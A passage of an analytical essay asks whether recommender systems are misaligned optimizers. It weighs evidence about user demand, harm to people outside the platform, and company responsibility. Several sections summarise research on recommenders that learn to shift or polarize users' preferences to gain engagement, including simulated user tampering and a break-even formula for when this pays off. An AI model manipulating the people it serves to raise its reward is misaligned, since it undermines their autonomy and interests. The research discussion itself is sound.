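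Suppose a user on the extreme left highlights an extreme-left article. The article rises on the list shown to left-wing users, making moderates more likely to click on it, and their clicks push it up further. The same happens on the right. D'Ignazi and colleagues first tested people's behaviour and found that those with more extreme views did highlight more. In their simulations, strong personalization combined with a large reward for highlighting led simulated users to click on more extreme and more polarized news.

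They then ran an experiment with hundreds of participants, comparing that combination with a list that had neither feature, and the results supported the model. The experiment shows that the combination can change what people click on, but it doesn't show how much each feature contributed. It also measured clicks rather than opinions, and participants chose from a short list on a site built for research.

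The result also depends on how the platform personalizes. The model gives moderate and extreme left-wing users the same list of articles. A recommender that could distinguish the two groups might keep extreme articles away from the moderates, much as TipTop's recommender limited toxic posts for the people who viewed the fewest of them.

Personalizing feeds for readers does not solve the problem for producers, however. Even if each of the 100 users got a feed that perfectly matched their tastes, a political party would still see that 36% of all clicks went to hostile posts. Counting comments instead of clicks could skew the party's picture further if the keenest users write most of the comments.

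### What people think everyone else wants

Readers can also mistake the most enthusiastic users for the public. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *We're getting the social media crisis wrong* (Programmable Mutter, 2025) that this mistake matters more than false information. Nobody can directly observe what millions of citizens think, so people rely on elections, opinion polls and now social media. Each gives a different picture of the public, and people adjust their political behaviour to fit it.

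Farrell takes his main example from an article about internet pornography. Most viewers never pay, so companies study the few who do and cater to their tastes. Taboo themes become prominent because they turn viewers into paying customers, even if most viewers don't prefer them. People, including teenagers, then get a distorted idea of what others want from sex, and some act on it.

Farrell thinks social media has a similar effect on politics. It can change what people believe about others' opinions without changing their own, and he says "this isn't brainwashing". A woman with moderate views on immigration might keep them but start to believe her party's other supporters are all hardliners. She might then keep quiet, which would make moderates look even rarer.

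Farrell's argument bears on Dan Williams's claim that social media revealed how common populist views were. Social media may have corrected errors in the old media's picture of the public and then introduced different ones. Farrell offers little data and asks readers to be sceptical. The best support comes from the Bluesky experiment, in which people who used an engagement-based feed overestimated how hostile the parties were to each other.

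Farrell also worries about platform owners. He says that Elon Musk has made X's algorithm favour his own posts. If so, some of what X users see reflects Musk's demand rather than their own or other users'.

### Newspapers and television

An obvious reply is that producers chased audiences, and often misjudged them, long before recommender systems existed. Late nineteenth-century newspapers competed for mass readership, and early film executives sometimes weighed their fan mail instead of reading it all. A vocal minority could already mislead producers. Munger also recounts how a BBC audience researcher came to distrust viewers' letters because most came from middle-class people and some people wrote repeatedly.

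But television advertisers mostly paid for the number of households watching, so a furious viewer counted the same as an inattentive one. A system that gives 30 points for a comment and one for a like gives far more weight to a viewer who is angry enough to comment. Producers also learn how their work performed sooner and in more detail than they could from letters or ticket sales.

Older media companies were also better protected from audience pressure. When there were only three big American television networks, they made enough money to pay for serious reporting that didn't maximize viewing. Even now, journalists don't have to follow audience figures. Munger cites research by Angèle Christin, who found that American news organizations relied on these figures less than French ones did, partly because American journalists cared about their standing in the profession. A YouTuber working alone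 has no editor or newsroom to help resist audience pressure, and may need this month's donations to pay the rent. A drawback of the old system was that it kept many popular opinions off the air.

Distribution has also changed. A newspaper delivered its dull but important stories to every subscriber along with the football results, but on a ranked feed each story has to attract its own audience. One company can also change the feed's rules for every publisher at once. In the first half of 2018, as Facebook changed its feed, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13%, ABC News's by 12% and Breitbart's by 46%.

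## What the critique does to the claim that recommenders are misaligned optimizers

When people call recommenders misaligned optimizers, they may be making any of four claims:

1. Ranking, more than people's existing tastes, causes them to consume extreme material.
2. Recommenders learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict.
3. Recommenders maximize engagement, which differs from what users would endorse on reflection.
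4. Recommenders harm people other than their users.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Evidence of demand strongly rebuts the first on some platforms and partly rebuts the second. It has little to do with the other two, because a feed can waste people's time or spread hatred of their neighbours while giving them what they already liked.

### Extreme viewing

The demand-side critique began as an answer to the first claim, and it is a good one for YouTube since 2019. Hostile attitudes in 2018 predicted who watched extremist channels in 2020, and subscribers accounted for most of the viewing. Bots that copied real users and then followed recommendations got videos that were less partisan than those the users watched. Little support remains for the idea that today's YouTube leads ordinary viewers to the far right.

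The demand-side critique is weaker for platforms other than YouTube. The heaviest viewers of toxic posts on TipTop saw about half as many once the app stopped personalizing their feeds, and X's ranked feed led some people to follow conservative activists. Even on YouTube, the company's own figures suggest that recommendations mattered much more before the 2019 changes.

Averages can also hide rare cases. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a review by academics and people who work on large recommenders, distinguishes polarization, in which a whole society's divisions harden, from radicalization, in which a few people reject mainstream norms and may turn to violence. It cites documented cases of far-right and Islamist radicalization that involved online recommendations, along with chat rooms, personal relationships and the person's own searches. It considers the studies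 available in 2022 too weakly designed to show how much recommendations had contributed. Chen's later study of YouTube is better, but it included so few heavy viewers of extremist channels that it could easily have missed a rare path to violence.

### What Russell's argument needs

Stuart Russell argues that a recommender can get more clicks by making people more predictable than by serving the tastes they already have. Whether this works depends on how far ahead the software plans.

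Let *r* be the share of items that a user clicks on when the recommender serves her present tastes. To change those tastes, it must first show her *k* items, and she clicks on a smaller share of these, *s*. Afterwards she clicks on a larger share than before, *r*′. Over *H* items, serving her present tastes gets *rH* clicks, while changing them gets *sk* + *r*′(*H* − *k*). Changing her is the better strategy if

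*H* > *k*(*r*′ − *s*) / (*r*′ − *r*)

In the earlier example, a woman clicked on 30% of items that suited her, 20% of ten strident political items, and 40% of the items that followed. The formula gives a break-even point of 10 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 20 items, so a system would change her tastes if it planned 100 items ahead but not if it planned 15 ahead.

So the argument holds only if training rewards more than the next click. Recommendations must also be able to change what people click on later, by enough to make up for the clicks lost at the start. And the software must be able to discover this strategy among all the other things that affect clicks, which the formula assumes it can do.

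Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, prove a more general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They point out that a recommender trained to maximize clicks over time is rewarded according to the user's preferences at the moment of each click, including any preferences the recommender itself has produced. Their theorem covers a user who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal strategy changes the user's preferences, provided the recommender plans far enough ahead.

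In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. The total is zero after two and positive after three or more. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to like them. No strategy is best by both his standards and those of the new Bob, who would want the system always to show them.

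Bob's case is a problem for the demand-side critique as well as for engineers. Researchers who examined his viewing after the change would find strong, sincere demand.

Having a recommender plan less far ahead isn't a reliable fix. A system that optimizes only for the next click will show people clickbait, which gets the click but loses their trust. A system that plans further ahead can detect that loss, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

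Serving whatever the user wanted at the start is not enough either. In another of their examples, Derek wants to be a poet, so his AI assistant encourages him. He becomes one and hates it, but the assistant keeps him writing because his original self would have approved. They compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person a system should serve. Each rule either rewards unwanted influence in some cases or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing.

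### Simulated users

The theorem describes a perfect optimizer, and real training may never find the strategy. Two simulations show that it sometimes can.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), another paper with Russell among its authors, simulated users have preferences that lie on a circle. The researchers made users less random in their choices at certain points on the circle, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there. They then compared a recommender that looked only one step ahead with others that used reinforcement learning, a method of training software to maximize reward over a series of actions:

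| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items by users' original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans for the long term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by users' initial standards. The recommender with the penalty got somewhat less engagement, but its recommendations were far better by those standards.

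The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. This could not have been Russell's strategy, because the recommender took no account of later rewards. People's tastes can therefore shift as a side effect of optimizing only for the next click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a more vivid example. Their software made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They assumed, based on research about real social media users, that seeing posts from the opposing side made users keener on their own side. The software spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which got few clicks, and in the second half it collected the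 reward by showing posts from the user's own side. It did not do this to centrists, because it had no way to polarize them.

A much cruder strategy that was not designed to polarize anyone earned nearly as much, yet repeated training kept producing the polarizing strategy. A small advantage may be enough for training to select a strategy.

Both simulations assume that recommendations influence users. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which long-term training would manipulate users, and that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is very different from an industrial recommender. Neither paper tests Russell's assumption that people with extreme views are more predictable.

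### Signs of the strategy in real systems

Some companies now train recommenders to optimize for more than the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the image-sharing site Pinterest tried to get people to come back. Return visits are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the engineers looked for behaviour within a single session that predicted them. Among people who had been active on no more than one day a week for two weeks, about 4% became active on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring a topic in depth were among the best early signs of this change.

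Pinterest's software now gives a recommendation credit for what the user saves or downloads later in the session, with more credit for actions that follow sooner. This partly meets the first requirement of Russell's argument. But most of the credit covers one session, which is a short time to change someone's tastes, and the paper contains no evidence that anybody's tastes changed. People may come back simply because they found more images they liked.

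Training can also give a recommender a long horizon by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a click-predicting system can improve its score by predicting better or by changing who its users are and what they like. Ordinary training on immediate results tends not to teach the system the second method. In their experiments, however, they trained several recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection favoured recommenders that had changed their users in ways that improved their scores, and users' interests drifted sooner and further than without it.

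A company does something similar when it tests several rankings for months and keeps the one that produces the most use. It could end up with a system that changes people even if no engineer programmed it to optimize over a long horizon. Krueger and colleagues showed this only in toy settings where recommendations affected users by design, so their result is a reason to check real systems, not evidence about them. Their work also suggests that an audience can become more predictable because unpredictable users leave.

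zdgroff's April 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, drew a useful discussion but no direct evidence that recommenders were already using Russell's strategy. Commenters offered anecdotes about cable news and cited a paper on Facebook's use of reinforcement learning to time notifications.

zdgroff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do what Russell described, but doubted that current ones could. Changing a person is hard, and any gain in clicks would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. Another commenter, reallyeli, suggested a simpler explanation: extreme political posts get clicks, so the software shows them, and people become more extreme as a result. When someone objected that the software's intentions were beside the point, reallyeli replied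 with a test. If extreme posts did not make people more predictable, would training still produce the same recommender? If so, Russell's explanation is unnecessary.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use nearly the same test in their formal definition. They say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it behaves differently from one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. Outsiders can't run this test on Facebook or X. But Russell's strategy should leave a trace in a company's records, because the software has to give up clicks at first. It would repeatedly show certain people items they were unlikely to click on, when it had others they were more likely to click on, and then get more clicks from those people later. If the simpler explanation is right, the software would not give up those early clicks.

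Russell's strategy can work only if people's tastes can change. The demand-side evidence from TipTop counts against a large effect, because users mostly kept forwarding the same mix of posts when their feeds changed. But the experiment on X found that seven weeks of ranking shifted some people's political opinions. This is evidence that feeds can change people, though not that X's software had learned to do so as a strategy, since ranking posts by popularity could have had the same effect.

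The remedy depends on which explanation is right, though the difference may not matter to the person whose opinions changed. Engineers might remove a learned strategy by shortening the horizon, but that wouldn't fix a side effect of chasing the next click. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, whatever the cause. Applying this limit requires a baseline for how preferences would have developed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that picks items at random as their baseline, which is roughly what TipTop gave two million people.

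Any such limit would also have to allow for changes people welcome. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that users often consent to having their tastes changed, and that recommenders should learn which changes they want. For example, a listener who asks a music service to help him learn to like jazz has no reason to object if his taste changes that way.

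### When serving an appetite is the failure

Suppose the demand-side critique were right about every viewer of extreme videos, so that all of them already had the taste and no recommendation ever changed anyone. Engagement could still be the wrong target, because people have appetites they would rather not indulge. A recommender that maximizes engagement will find and serve those appetites, and it will do so more thoroughly as it gets better at predicting behaviour. Evidence that viewers already had these appetites doesn't count against this argument, which assumes that they did.

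Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between what software is optimized to do, which is to predict observable behaviour, and the human goals that the predictions are supposed to serve. The misalignment is "functional, not intended", since the software is working as its designers meant it to.

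Lerman proposes three causes. People's quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than their considered judgments, so software learns them best. What the software learns affects what people see, and their responses become its next training data. Across millions of users, these loops produce results that nobody chose, such as a false impression of what most people think.

If this is right, more data and better predictions will not help. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate the point with a model in which a recommender picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day. Each video has some features that appeal to the user's real preferences, such as genre and characters, and others that exploit weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

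P = exp(−*a* − *b*)

where *a* measures how badly the video fits her preferences and *b* how badly it fits her weaknesses. Its value to her is 10 − 100*a*, compared with zero for doing something else. Her weaknesses affect whether she watches but not what she gets out of it.

Suppose a recommender can show her either of two videos (the numbers are invented). The first is a mediocre match for her preferences (*a* = 0.15) but an excellent match for her weaknesses (*b* = 0.05). She has an 82% chance of finishing it, and it would leave her 5 points worse off. The second suits her preferences (*a* = 0.05) but does not exploit her weaknesses (*b* = 0.6). She has a 52% chance of finishing it, and it would leave her 5 points better off. A recommender that maximizes completed views picks the first.

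In the full simulation, a recommender with complete information about its users got them to finish about 77% of videos but left them worse off, with an average score of about −2.4. One that always picked the video they would enjoy most got them to finish only about 46%, with an average score of about +3. A third recommender started with information about users' preferences but not their weaknesses, and it served them worse as it learned more about them.

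The model assumes that preferences and weaknesses are separate and equally powerful, which nobody has established for real videos. It shows how a recommender that predicts people perfectly could fail them, but not how often this happens.

Lerman also uses the MusicLab experiment to show that popularity is a poor guide to what people value, even without personalization. Participants in separate groups chose from the same unknown songs, ranked by how often earlier participants in their group had downloaded them. Songs that got an early lead drew more attention and pulled further ahead, and different songs became hits in different groups. People's judgments of a song's quality without the rankings only weakly predicted its success. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers, later worked on the study of YouTube browsing that defenders of the demand-side critique often cite.

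Lerman's argument is theoretical and too broad. The paper attributes political polarization, adolescent depression and eating disorders to the same mechanism, while accepting that researchers still dispute whether social media causes mental illness. American polarization was also rising long before ranked feeds existed. And if engagement were as bad a guide to what users want as the paper suggests, Twitter users should have disliked the posts that ranking chose for them, yet in Milli's study they slightly preferred them overall. The mismatch between engagement and preference appeared in political posts, much as it did in the conflict between X's feed and its users' values.

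Some evidence about demand, such as subscriptions and Milli's ratings, bears on this claim because it reflects more deliberate choices. Clicks and watch time don't help, because the dispute is over what they mean.

### The target of the post

A man who enjoys attacks on Muslims, and who would still endorse that enjoyment after careful thought, has no reason to complain about a feed that supplies them, but the people under attack do. The Muslim shopkeeper whom one TipTop post accused of making tea with urine could be harmed by the post even if he never used the app, because his customers might have.

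A post's engagement score doesn't include harm to the shopkeeper unless the company adds a separate rule for it. Better alignment with users wouldn't necessarily help him. If TipTop ranked posts by its users' most considered preferences instead of engagement, some users would still want to see the post.

The shopkeeper is affected by how many people see the post and what they do next, whether or not they already disliked Muslims. So the part of the demand-side reply that bears on his case is the claim that people would have found the material anyway. That was not entirely true on TipTop. When the app stopped personalizing their feeds, the users who had viewed the most toxic material forwarded about a third fewer toxic posts, although they may have found others elsewhere.

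The evidence that ranking causes serious harm to outsiders is still thin. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites the human rights abuses in Myanmar, where the military used social media to spread hate speech and disinformation against the Rohingya minority, but the review doesn't separate the effect of ranking from the military's ability to post. It suggests that recommendations may have helped COVID-19 spread, since misinformation seems to have reduced vaccination, but says that nobody had studied this directly. Its other examples are more mundane, such as a recommender that sends crowds of visitors to a once obscure place.

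Anyone who makes the fourth claim therefore needs evidence of harm and a comparison with what would have happened under a different feed. Showing that the audience was willing does not rebut the claim, just as a newspaper could not answer a libel suit by proving that its readers enjoyed the article.

### Casinos, operators and random feeds

Critics of the misalignment charge can reply that it is too broad, since it would also apply to casinos and tabloids. Both profit from appetites that people regret, but people don't generally call them misaligned AI. In the Forum thread, Ozzie Gooen noted that people tell similar stories about relatives transformed by cable news.

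It seems right to accept the comparison with casinos and tabloids. A casino that maximizes gamblers' losses has a goal that many gamblers would not endorse, and governments regulate casinos even though gamblers walk in by choice. The comparison does weaken the idea that recommenders are a new kind of danger. But recommenders may be unusually good at causing this old problem, because they can test thousands of items on each person and learn which ones work, while a tabloid editor chooses one front page for everyone.

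Another reply is that the software isn't misaligned, because it does what its operator told it to do. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* stresses that teams of people choose a recommender's objectives and evaluate the results. Facebook's staff, for example, decided to weight a comment 30 times as heavily as a like. On this view, the conflict is between a company and the public, and calling it an AI problem shifts blame away from the company.

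This argument is partly right, and it is a good reason to be wary of the phrase "the algorithm did it". But operators choose a target without knowing everything the software will do to reach it. YouTube did not want misleading thumbnails, and X's former head of product blamed the platform's reply predictor for ragebait. In these cases, the software did something that neither its operator nor its users wanted. Once a company knows about such a problem and keeps the target because changing it would reduce engagement, the failure is mostly the company's. The argument also weakens the claim that recommenders only reflect demand, since someone at the company decided what they would amplify.

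For people who build recommenders, the most natural reply is that users prefer these feeds to random ones. Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that improving recommenders was among the best things that people with technical skills could do. A puzzled commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender replied that people would certainly rather have Netflix's suggestions than random ones, so in that basic sense the system was already aligned, and that without a way to measure alignment, nobody could tell whether they were improving it. The commenter added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so it has a reason to provide what people think is worth paying for.

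However, beating a random feed is a very low standard. A canteen that serves only chips does better than one that serves random items from the larder, but it could still do much better. Another commenter, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to watching more than the commenter wanted, suggested asking instead whether a person is better off because the recommender exists. The argument from subscriptions is stronger, but it applies better to Netflix than to TikTok, which is free and which many students would pay to abolish.

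The Netflix employee was right that the charge needs a measurement. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint about the essay's evidence that recommenders cause addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalization. In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". Shah also warned that well-meant changes could backfire. If a company trained its feed on people's considered judgments and those people disapproved of "unvirtuous fun", the feed might become so dull that everyone left.

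Researchers have since produced better measurements, including Milli's ratings and the experiment on X. These show some mismatch between feeds and users, but nothing on the scale the essay first described.

### From choice to blame

The demand-side critique goes wrong when its defenders infer from "users chose it" that "users wanted it", and then that "no one else is responsible". Most scholars who developed the critique don't go this far, but it is an easy mistake to make.

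The first step assumes that observing what people do is enough to understand what they want, which Kleinberg and colleagues consider the mistaken assumption behind modern platforms. A click on an extreme video is evidence of some interest in it, but not evidence that the person would have looked for it or would choose a feed full of similar videos.

The second step fails even when people did want what they got, because the viewer's responsibility doesn't reduce the company's. If a man asks a website for his former wife's new address and the website carelessly sends it, both are at fault. The company's responsibility depends partly on what it knew, what it could have done, and how much that would have cost.

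The website's part in the harm might be smaller because the man could have found the address elsewhere, but that depends on how easily he could have found it and whether he would have bothered. The heaviest viewers on TipTop could have searched the app for the toxic posts it had stopped recommending, but they hardly did.

Once Facebook had found in its own tests that a ranking change would reduce the spread of false posts, it was partly responsible for how far those posts travelled, however much people enjoyed sharing them.
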